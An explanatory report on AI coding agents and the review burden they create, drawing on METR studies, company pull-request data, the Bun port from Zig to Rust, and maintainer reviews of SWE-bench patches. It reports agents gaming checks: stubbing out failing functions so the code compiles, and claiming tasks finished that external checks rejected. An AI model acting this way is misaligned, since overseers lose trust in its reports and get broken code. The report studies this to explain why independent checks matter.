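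The omitted cases are mostly those where people expected AI to help most, so the estimates probably understate the speedup. METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, based partly on conversations with participants, but calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It is working on new study designs, including shorter and better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that developers can't choose.

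The update gives only total times, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 9% for reviewing and cleaning up. That share could have risen or fallen. Better code needs less cleaning up, but a developer who hands a whole change to AI has more finished code to read at once. Some of that reading may fall to the colleague who reviews the pull request, whose time is included in company review data but not in either METR experiment. Some participants also told METR that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed when they used AI, so part of any time saved or lost could reflect a different standard of work.

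## Code review in companies that adopted coding agents

METR's trial timed developers but not the colleagues who reviewed their pull requests. Company records cover reviewers, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them. They show review load (how many pull requests people reviewed), whether reviewers left comments, and review latency (how many hours or days passed before someone approved a change). None of the studies below reports how many minutes people spent reviewing, so they can't give a checking ratio. They do show how companies responded once agents produced code faster than people could read it.

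### A company that set out to double its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for unlimited use of the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. Its records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

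The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. The target applied to everyone, so if the whole company had started splitting its work into smaller pull requests, a plain before-and-after comparison would have made the increase look like an effect of AI.

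Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The study's main estimate links AI use to a 1.46-fold increase. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with further use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Some other statistical methods gave smaller estimates.

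The figures on how much people reviewed are company-wide trends with no such comparison, so other changes at the company may have contributed to them.

### Where the extra pull requests went

The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and its human reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

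These percentages apply to a much larger total than before. The table converts them into counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025. This rough calculation assumes the percentages and the volumes refer to the same months.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7× |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9× |
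| None | 11 | 99 | 9× |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1× |

Pull requests that no person reviewed increased ninefold. Those with a written comment increased 1.7-fold, or about 1.1-fold per reviewer. This fits He and colleagues' finding that the median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. To keep commenting on 39% of pull requests, each reviewer would have had to comment on about twice as many.

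The doubled load includes pull requests that no person reviewed. Without those, each reviewer handled about 1.6 times as many as before. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so reviewers typically had more to read in each one.

An approval without a comment is weak evidence of a shallow check. The reviewer may have read every line for half an hour and found nothing wrong, or may have approved the change after ten seconds. Meta's TimeSpent measure would help distinguish these cases, but the study did not include a similar measure. Automated review also adds some reading, because bots wrote about half of all comments and someone has to decide which of those to act on.

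### What slower reviews and steady reverts can show

After June 2025, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusted for size. This is elapsed time, not time reviewers spent reading. It is measured from when a reviewer posts the first review or comment, so it leaves out any reading before that. If a reviewer studied a change for two hours, then approved and merged it immediately, the figure would not include those two hours.

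AI-authored pull requests also drew about 9% more human comments, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. He and his colleagues think reviewers were engaging more with the code rather than sending more of it back, and they attribute the delay to a shortage of reviewers' time. The 20% probably understates the difference reviewers faced, since it compares changes of equal size. AI-authored pull requests were typically larger, with a median of 66 changed lines compared with 41 for the rest.

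Merge times can also fall because people check less. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first edit to merge, and this threshold fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a written human comment, the threshold was about 63 hours before the rise in volume, peaked near 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because a smaller share of changes went through this slower kind of review, so the improvement does not by itself show that reviewers became faster.

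The study's main evidence on errors that review missed is the number of reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. This share should have risen if lighter review had let through many changes that visibly broke something, so the fall is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

The share of pull requests that are reverts is a much weaker measure of the total number of faults. At the April 2026 level of AI use, reverts per developer rose by an estimated 40%, while all pull requests rose by 80%. A developer who used to open 100 pull requests, including 2 reverts, would now open 180, including 2.8 reverts. The share would fall from 2% to about 1.6% even though more changes were undone. Revert counts also leave out faults that nobody notices and faults that developers repair without undoing the change. Security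 holes and code that is hard to maintain can go unnoticed for months.

Teams often fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but the records can't show whether they fixed old faults or new ones in AI-written code. He and colleagues tested for a link between AI-authored changes and bug fixes by looking at what developers did in the week after merging such a change. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they may have just been busier. The test misses fixes by other people and fixes made after that week, so it would not detect a modest rise in errors that got past review if those errors took a long time to surface.

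### The same measures across 655 firms

A company with unlimited AI tools and an explicit target is unusual. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, covers a much larger group of companies, with data from the analytics company Jellyfish. It compares firms before and after they adopted coding agents, using differences in adoption dates. The version of 14 November 2026 covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). The October figures in the table come from Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026).

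| Change after adopting agents | October version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Elapsed time | +49%, submission to merge | +56.1%, submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished work items | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |

TechRadar's *Les agents IA écrivent beaucoup plus de code* gives the October increase in days, from 7.03 to 10.48. It describes this as review time, but the figures measure the total time from submission to merge.

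The November version separates the wait for a reviewer, which grew by 59.9%, from "active review", which grew by 58.5%. Woodruff doesn't explain how Chen and Stratton measured active review. If it runs from a reviewer's first action to the approval, then like other latency measures it includes time when the reviewer wasn't working on the review.

Another of their estimates suggests that attention per pull request rose much less. After adoption, firms put 43.4% more labour into reviewing and 22.7% less into coding. If the 43.4% and the 35.7% rise in pull requests are both changes in firm totals, review labour per pull request rose by only about 6% (1.434 / 1.357 = 1.06), and the rest of the increase came from having more pull requests to review.

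These firms seem to have responded differently from the company that He and colleagues studied. They moved people into reviewing, and comments per pull request went up. According to Infobae, the share of pull requests that reviewers returned for corrections nearly doubled in the October version of the paper. After reading the paper, Woodruff withdrew his claim from a few days earlier that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp. He also points out that firms paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

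The 35% increase in comments may overstate the increase in human comments, because AI reviewers write some of them. By March 2026, AI reviewers wrote 23% of review comments in the October data. If the 35% increase includes those comments and AI wrote none before, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.77 = 1.04). More returned pull requests could mean that reviewers were more careful, that the code was worse, or both.

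Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Like reverts, bug reports count only faults that someone noticed and recorded, and the paper has no data on outages. In Chen and Stratton's interviews with 21 people, one engineer described outages that AI-written changes had caused, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code.

Hiring more reviewers may not shorten the queue quickly, because new staff would not know the code. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer was already familiar with it.

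Waiting time may also depend on who is responsible for a change. LinearB, which sells tools for measuring software teams, analysed 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations. Those opened by agents waited more than five times as long for review as the others, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests waited only about 15% longer for a first review, adjusted for size. The two studies use different definitions, but ownership could explain part of the gap. ETN notes that an agent's change may have no clear owner to see it through review, while the AI-authored changes in the other study belonged to individual developers.

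### From more code to a few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code developers wrote with AI led to releases. They combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, with records of their AI use. With autocomplete, developers made 40% more commits (saved sets of changes). Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased moderately, but total usage did not increase.

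The paper attributes the gap to human bottlenecks and estimates an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. If AI work became 10% cheaper relative to human work, producers would raise the ratio of AI to human work by only about 2.5%. Elasticities range from zero, where producers always need the two in fixed proportions, to very high values, where either could do the other's job.

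A standard formula in economics shows what such a low elasticity implies. Let A be the amount of AI work and H the amount of human work, both starting at 1, with equal weights chosen only for illustration. An elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If human work stays the same, doubling AI work raises output by 21%, and increasing it by 180% raises output by 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise output by only 26%, because the human half does not grow. This limit is similar to the speedup ceiling for a single task. Doubling both human and AI work would double output.

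The 30% figure doesn't show how much of the human bottleneck is code review, because people also have to decide what to build, test it with users and prepare the release. Commits are also an imperfect measure of work. An agent may commit more often than a person would for the same work, which would make the gap between 180% and 30% look larger than it is.

### When finished changes wait for a release

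Some people argue that other steps constrain software development more than review does. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly says product decisions, design reviews, quality assurance, compliance and release processes have always held software back. An early version of Chen and Stratton's paper found no significant increase in features shipped, and Jellyfish made a similar point in response, naming requirements, design, testing, deployment and coordination alongside code review.

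Many companies also release finished changes in batches. Thoughtworks' *An incremental approach to AI-first software development* cites a 2024 survey by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, in which 60% of teams released between once a week and twice a year. If a change has to wait for the next release anyway, a few more days in review may seem harmless.

Releasing changes in batches can absorb longer review times for some changes, but it does not reduce the average delay. Suppose a firm releases every 14 days and reviews take 3.45 days longer, the increase that TechRadar reports. If developers finish changes at random times, about three-quarters of the changes still make the same release and the rest come out 14 days later, so the average delay is still about 3.45 days. Batching prevents the delay only if developers submit their work early enough for the longer review to finish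 before the release.

The objection is stronger when a later step has limited capacity. If testers can handle only 50 changes per release and reviewers approve 80, then 30 must wait for testing. Faster review would only make that backlog grow sooner, and extra reviewers would not increase the number of changes that reach users.

O'Reilly supports its argument with data from CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests. Across 28 million runs, there was a lot of activity on separate copies of the code where developers try out changes, but flat or falling activity on the main version. This doesn't settle the question, because code review normally takes place before a change enters the main version, so a review bottleneck would produce the same pattern. If changes were mainly waiting for release, many of them would probably have reached the main version already. The article also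 cites Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, as saying that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but verification, code review and security do.

How much a firm gains from faster review depends on whether another step would then limit its output. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. The higher figure is too optimistic for any firm where testing, compliance or the release schedule would become the next limit. Review takes up reviewers' time whether or not it limits output, since reading a change takes the same attention whether it ships that afternoon or next month.

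### What reviewers report

LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and team leads in the United States and Europe in 2026. According to Inc. Russia, 45% called code review the main obstacle to releasing software on time, 38% said reviews had become slower since their teams adopted AI, and 25% said reviews had become faster.

Most respondents (82%) said people at their company still review most or all AI-generated code by hand. But 58% said they understand only the code's general intent, and another 11% mainly check that it runs and passes automated tests. Only 26% were confident that they understand AI-written code as well as code written by a person. A high rate of human review therefore doesn't show that the reviewers understand how the code works.

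Some reviewers blame the people who submit code for leaving the checking to them. *An endless stream of AI slop*, a study by Baltes, Cheong and Treude that He and colleagues cite, takes its title from how developers describe the burden. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists a discussion thread about managing the review bottleneck "when junior devs push unverified AI slop". If the person submitting the code doesn't check it, a colleague has to.

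In an August 2026 survey of 705 developers by BairesDev, a software outsourcing company, 67% said they were spending more time checking AI output and 52% said they were spending more time fixing its mistakes. Inc. Russia also reported the results. The survey did not time the developers' work. The share who used AI for at least half of their code had risen from 12% to 42% in a year, so they could be spending more time on checking because there is more AI code, rather than because each change takes longer to check.

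Few companies in LeadDev's survey collect the data that would show whether partial understanding lets more defects through. Only 22% of respondents said their company counts defects found after release, while 30% said theirs tracks how much it uses AI models. Another 24% said their company doesn't measure how effective its reviews are.

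## Porting Bun: a large code change checked by a compiler and tests

Reviewers at the companies above still looked at most of the changes that agents wrote. But in May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner merged a change to Bun of about a million lines, far more than anyone could have read in the time he took. He relied mostly on automated checks to decide whether it was good enough. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages, bundles files and runs tests. Users download it more than 22 million times a month.

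*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents ported Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Sumner supervised about 50 agent workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. The work cost about $165,000 at public prices. He wanted to switch because Zig makes programmers free memory themselves, and Bun kept crashing or leaking memory when its code freed something too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

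Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and most of the figures below are his. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the port works. In July, he found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which suggests that Anthropic was already shipping the new version to users.

### The order of the checks

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing rules for translating Zig into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory, other agents checked their proposals, and Sumner read over the resulting documents. He tested the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

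For each change, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made corrections. The reviewing agents saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume the change was wrong. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives rough durations for the main stages of the port.

| Stage | Main check | Result |
|---|---|---|
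| Translating the files, about 2 days | Two AI reviewers per change | A full translation that did not yet run |
| Compiling, about 12 hours | Rust compiler | About 16,000 errors for agents to fix |
| Running simple commands | Whether Bun started | An immediate crash, which agents fixed |
| Running tests locally, about 2 days | Existing test suite | Agents fixed failures file by file |
| Running tests on six platforms, about 3 days | Existing test suite | 972 failing test files at first, 23 two days later, then none |
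| Just before the merge | Sumner tried commands by hand and confirmed that the tests were running | Merged on 14 May |
| After the merge | AI security reviews, fuzzing and use of preview versions | 19 known regressions by July |

A regression is something that worked before a change and no longer works after it. Sumner says his team has fixed all 19.

The agents sometimes satisfied a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to make everything compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments justifying workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

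Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics complained that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both statements could be true, and editing a test can be legitimate. For example, one test passed only if Bun reported an error on a file with 25,000 nested tables. The Rust version used less memory and read the file successfully, so the test failed. But an edit can also make a test pass by hiding a fault, so someone has to read the test edits even if they don't read all the code.

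### How long reading the code would have taken

Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows and reading their output. He checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the Zig and Rust versions and following the translation rules. He also says he read "a lot of the code" himself with the two versions side by side, but doesn't say how many lines or how long it took.

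The table shows estimates of how long one person would have needed to read everything once. Each estimate is the number of lines divided by a reading speed, which is assumed rather than measured in this project. The first column of results uses the size of the Zig program, and the second uses the 1,009,272 lines that the merged change added.

| Assumed reading speed | 535,496 lines | 1,009,272 lines |
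|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour | 2,677 hours | 5,046 hours |
| 400 lines an hour | 1,339 hours | 2,523 hours |
| 1,000 lines an hour | 535 hours | 1,009 hours |

At 400 lines an hour, reading a program as long as the original would take about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks. If Sumner had read at that speed day and night for all 11 days, he would have covered about 106,000 lines, roughly a tenth of what he merged.

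Sumner guesses that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. At 1,800 working hours each, that is 5,400 hours, so a 1,340-hour read would give a checking ratio of 0.25. If Sumner worked 12 hours a day on the actual port, or 132 hours in all, the saving in human hours would be about 41-fold. Adding a full read would cut it to 3.7-fold (5,400 / 1,472), even if the reader found nothing to fix. The 41-fold figure leaves out the work after the merge and the years people spent building the tests.

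### What each kind of check catches

A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run. Rust's compiler includes a type checker and also tracks which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory. It applies these rules to every path through the code, including paths that no test ever runs. But it doesn't know what the program is supposed to do. Suppose a shop ships orders of 50 or more for free and charges 5 for the rest:

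```rust
fn shipping(total: u32) -> u32 {
    if total > 50 { 0 } else { 5 }
}
```

This function compiles because it takes a number and returns a number, as declared. A test with an order of exactly 50 fails because the function charges 5 when it should charge nothing. If the only tests use orders of 20 and 80, they pass and the fault goes undetected.

The port had a similar fault. UTF-16 stores each character in two or four bytes, so a text with an odd number of bytes has one left over. The Zig version ignored the extra byte, but the Rust version crashed, even though it had compiled and passed the whole test suite.

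Rust's compiler also can't rule out memory errors in sections marked *unsafe*, which the port needs partly because Bun uses libraries written in C and C++. In July, these sections contained about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust, so the compiler greatly reduces how much code a person looking for memory errors has to read first. Reading those sections would take about 68 hours at 400 lines an hour. The reader would also need to read some of the surrounding code, because whether an unsafe line is correct can depend on what the rest of the program does with its result.

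A *unit test* checks one small part of a program, such as the shipping function, and an *integration test* checks that several parts work together. Bun's suite has about 60,000 tests containing 1.39 million comparisons on Linux. The suite is written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so it could test the Rust version without translation.

Even a large test suite misses bugs in behaviour it doesn't test, and it may test a different build from the one users run. Bun's Zig code put a necessary step inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true while the program runs. The Rust translation used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes, along with the step inside it, from release builds, the versions that users run. This broke automatic reloading of some web pages during development. The debug build, which programmers use while they work, ran correctly, so tests that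 used only that build would have passed.

A port also allows *differential testing*, in which the old and new programs receive the same inputs and another program flags any difference in their outputs, so nobody has to write down the expected answers. This could have caught the UTF-16 crash, or a regression that made Bun print the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr". It would miss mistakes that both versions share, and the agents copied at least one indexing error from the Zig code. It would also flag improvements, such as reading the 25,000 nested tables, so someone would have to decide whether each difference was a fault. Sumner describes agents comparing the two versions' source code but doesn't mention a separate comparison of their outputs on generated inputs.

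With *randomly generated tests*, a person writes a general rule and a program tries it on many inputs. For example, compressing and then decompressing a file should always give back the original. These tests can find cases that nobody thought of, but only if the generator produces them often enough, so whoever writes the generator still has to know which kinds of input matter. The UTF-16 crash needed a two-byte marker at the start of the text and an odd number of bytes after it. A generator that chose every byte at random would produce a particular marker about once in 65,536 tries, and only half of those texts would have an odd length. It would need about 393,000 inputs for a 95% chance of finding the crash. If it always started with the marker, five inputs would give a 97% chance.

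*Fuzzing* runs a program on huge numbers of unusual or damaged inputs, usually to make it crash. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new part of the code and varies it further. After the merge, Sumner's team set one up for the parts of Bun that read structured text such as JavaScript and CSS. It had run them 100 billion times by July, which led to about 15 pull requests. The fuzzer sends what it finds to Claude, which writes a fix and a test that reproduces the bug, and people review the result. Fuzzing is much less useful for faults that don't cause a crash. The output "oxfmtr", for example, would look normal unless another check compared it with the correct name.

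The AI reviewers could catch faults that the compiler could not. In one case, Bun called a C library to close a connection, but Rust freed the connection's memory before the library had finished with it. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code compiled, but a reviewing agent noticed the problem from the change alone. Sumner doesn't say how many faults these reviewers missed or how many of their objections were wrong. If they reviewed all the code, as he describes, the regressions show that they missed some faults.

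### Whether the tests were good enough

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, criticizes the decision to trust the test suite. He asks why anyone should expect it to catch the bugs in a million unreviewed lines of Rust if it missed so many in the Zig version. Sumner says the team was already fuzzing Bun before the port, but Kelley says the team had told him it wasn't. Relations between the two projects had broken down by then, but Kelley's argument about the tests doesn't depend on who is right about the fuzzing.

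The old bugs show that the suite had gaps, especially around memory and rarely used error handling, and a port can introduce new faults in the same gaps. But the suite only had to show that the Rust version behaved like the Zig version in the situations it covered, not that Bun was free of bugs. It could probably detect a great many differences, since 972 test files failed at first. Rust's compiler also catches some of the memory errors that the tests had missed. The 19 regressions came from behaviour that neither the tests nor the compiler covered. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original program, counting only the faults that someone had noticed by July.

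Some critics question how much the compiler protects this code. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 uses of unsafe code. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes a bug report in which ordinary Rust code could read memory the program had already freed. An unsafe section prevented the compiler from detecting the error.

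*Miri*, a tool that runs Rust code and checks for memory errors and similar faults, can detect this one, but only when a test reaches the faulty code. According to its documentation, Miri can't guarantee that unsafe sections are safe for the rest of the program to use. Sumner's team now runs Miri on a growing part of Bun's code. He expects the amount of unsafe code to fall as they rewrite the literal translation in a more typical Rust style.

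The stable release came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Shortly before the release, Piirainen complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* about repeated missed dates and more than 5,000 open pull requests. The team was also adding features and fixing older bugs during those 14 weeks, so the period doesn't measure checking time. The next version, Bun v1.4.1, fixed another 202 issues, but that total doesn't show how many came from the port.

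The port seems to have fixed some of the problems that prompted it. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that no longer occurred in the Rust one. In one test, after bundling the same small project 2,000 times, Bun was using 609 MB of memory instead of 6,745 MB. Some of this improvement came from better leak detection that the team added after the port. Kelley argues that the team could have fixed many of Bun's bugs in Zig by spending more time on them.

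### Building a check once and using it many times

Suppose a check costs C to build and r each time someone uses it. If people use it n times, each use costs

C/n + r.

In an invented example, a test takes 120 minutes to write and one minute of attention per run, while checking the same thing by hand takes 13 minutes. If the test runs only once, it takes 121 minutes in total, much longer than checking by hand. Over ten runs the average falls to 13 minutes per run, the same as checking by hand, and over 1,000 runs it falls to 1.12 minutes. The example assumes that the test catches as much as the person would and never needs updating.

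Bun's developers had written the tests long before the port began. Sumner's agents could use them from the first day, and during the port the team's servers ran at least part of the suite in 135 builds. Running the tests still took work. Some used up every available network connection or started about 10,000 processes, and the machine crashed several times even after Sumner had limited the resources the tests could use.

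A test suite can also serve several projects. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bun now runs 1,517 more tests from Node.js, an older program that does much the same job, every time someone changes the code. In October, the team added a type checker for TypeScript, ported from an existing one. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports that it passes all of TypeScript's own conformance tests. Tests written for the Rust version also help its competitors. The developer of Buz, which continues the Zig version, aims to pass all of Bun's new tests, according to OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig*.

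A new feature usually has no earlier program to copy and no existing tests. When Sumner's team had to decide what Bun should do with an odd byte at the end of a text, it could ignore the byte, as the old program did. For a new feature, someone has to decide what should happen and then write tests for it. Those decisions take human time even if an agent writes the tests, and at first that time is spread over few uses. Gergely says that repeating Bun's port elsewhere would take an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. Few new features start with such a suite, so the 11-day port is little evidence of how quickly someone could check a new program of the same size.

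### When the agent writes the tests too

If an agent misunderstands a request, its tests can contain the same misunderstanding as its code, so C may not be close to zero even when the agent writes the tests in seconds. In the shipping example, an agent that thinks free delivery starts above 50 would write the faulty function and a test that expects a delivery charge of 5 on an order of 50, and the test would always pass. More tests based on the same reading would not catch the error, and they would make the code look better checked than it is.

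An agent can submit work as finished when an outside check would reject it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted finished work every time, but an external check accepted only 44% of it. The comparison doesn't isolate tests that the agent wrote, so it can't show how many faults such tests miss, but it does show why acceptance should depend on something the agent doesn't control.

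A few checks provide some of that independence with little extra work. A test for a bug fix should fail on the old code and pass on the new code, which a program can confirm. In a port, the agent's tests can run on the original program first, and a failure there suggests that the agent has misunderstood how the program behaves. For a new feature, someone can deliberately put faults into the code and see whether any tests fail. If changing "more than 50" to "50 or more" makes a test fail, the tests cover that boundary. But the failing test could be the mistaken one that expects a charge on an order of 50, so this method can't show which answer is right.

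A person who knows the shop's rule could spot the mistake in seconds by reading that one test. Reading the tests can therefore take much less time than reading the code, if the tests are short and state their expected results plainly. The reader also has to think of cases the agent left out, which is harder because the tests give no hint of them. Tests rarely check whether code is clear or fits the rest of the project, which is one reason maintainers reject patches that pass every test.

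## Patches that pass their tests and still need a reviewer

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers reject AI-written code that has passed its tests. The patches (sets of code changes) came from attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets a description of a bug or missing feature and the code as it stood before a person fixed it. An automated grader then runs tests that the agent never sees. Some check the fix, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

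METR recruited four active maintainers of three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and decided whether they would merge each one or request changes. The main analysis covers the 265 patches that had passed the grader. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI.

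### Why the human patches are the baseline

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though every one had once been good enough to merge. Most of the rejected ones came close, since they rated about 85% of all the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Maintainers disagree about the last details, so some rejections of AI patches probably reflect the reviewer's taste too. METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a 34% acceptance rate becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

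On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps give the averages behind them. If g is the percentage of attempts that passed the grader and m is the percentage that maintainers accepted, then

g − m = 34.9 and g − m/0.68 = 24.2,

so g is about 58 and m about 23. The maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment.

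The 68% baseline is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so it's unclear whether the larger gap came from stricter project standards or a stricter reviewer.

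The agents had one attempt each, while human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable patches, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Feedback would probably make many of the rejected patches mergeable, but writing comments and reading the new version would add to the maintainer's checking time.

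METR asked the maintainers how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves. Those answers would give a checking ratio, but the published results include neither. They also don't show how many faults the maintainers missed in the patches they accepted.

### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. METR charts the share of each reason but gives no percentages in the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Many of Claude Opus 4's attempts passed tests they would previously have failed, and fell short only on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

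The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of rejections were for basic functional errors. Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, interprets the results more favourably in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026). He points out that maintainers rarely rejected patches for breaking other code, and considers the quality rejections partly a matter of opinion.

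The mix of reasons affects how much checking the patches need. A linter, a program that flags breaches of style rules, can catch some quality problems before anyone reads the code. The maintainers didn't have one, because METR had uploaded the patches to old copies of the projects where the usual automated checks no longer ran. In a working project, some of the problems they complained about might therefore have taken no human time to catch. A patch that passes its tests without solving the problem takes longer to catch, because the reviewer has to understand what the person who reported the problem wanted.

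One condition favoured the agents. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which a real project would often demand.

### How much work a passing patch still needs

An earlier METR study, from August 2025, estimated how long such patches take to fix. METR gave 18 tasks from two of the projects in its randomized trial to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 patches, and none could be merged without changes.

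They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch mergeable. For the four patches that passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes and the minimum was 15. The original maintainers took an average of 1.3 hours (78 minutes) to do the tasks themselves, so repairing a passing patch would take about a third as long as doing the work by hand. Based on the two repair averages, the 11 patches that failed would take about 48 minutes each, or roughly 60% of the maintainers' time.

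| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

The tests distinguished the two groups well on the core function and barely on anything else. But only four patches passed, so each one counts for 25 percentage points.

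The repair times are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code, and they leave out checking time. If reading a passing patch and working out what it lacks took 20 minutes, checking and repair would total 46 minutes, and the agent would save 32 of the 78 minutes. If checking took 52 minutes, the agent would save no time. The patches that passed may have been for easier tasks, in which case 78 minutes overstates how long a person would have needed.

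### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail a patch that does what the user asked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

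In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. One problem was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type annotations when drawing diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which wasn't in the description, so a patch that did the same job under another name would fail before the tests started. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One human fix corrected three separate faults in a mathematical function, and its tests covered all three, but the agent was told about only one.

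OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. METR had also checked for wrongly rejected patches and found them on only one of 27 problems, but its sample was small and not random.

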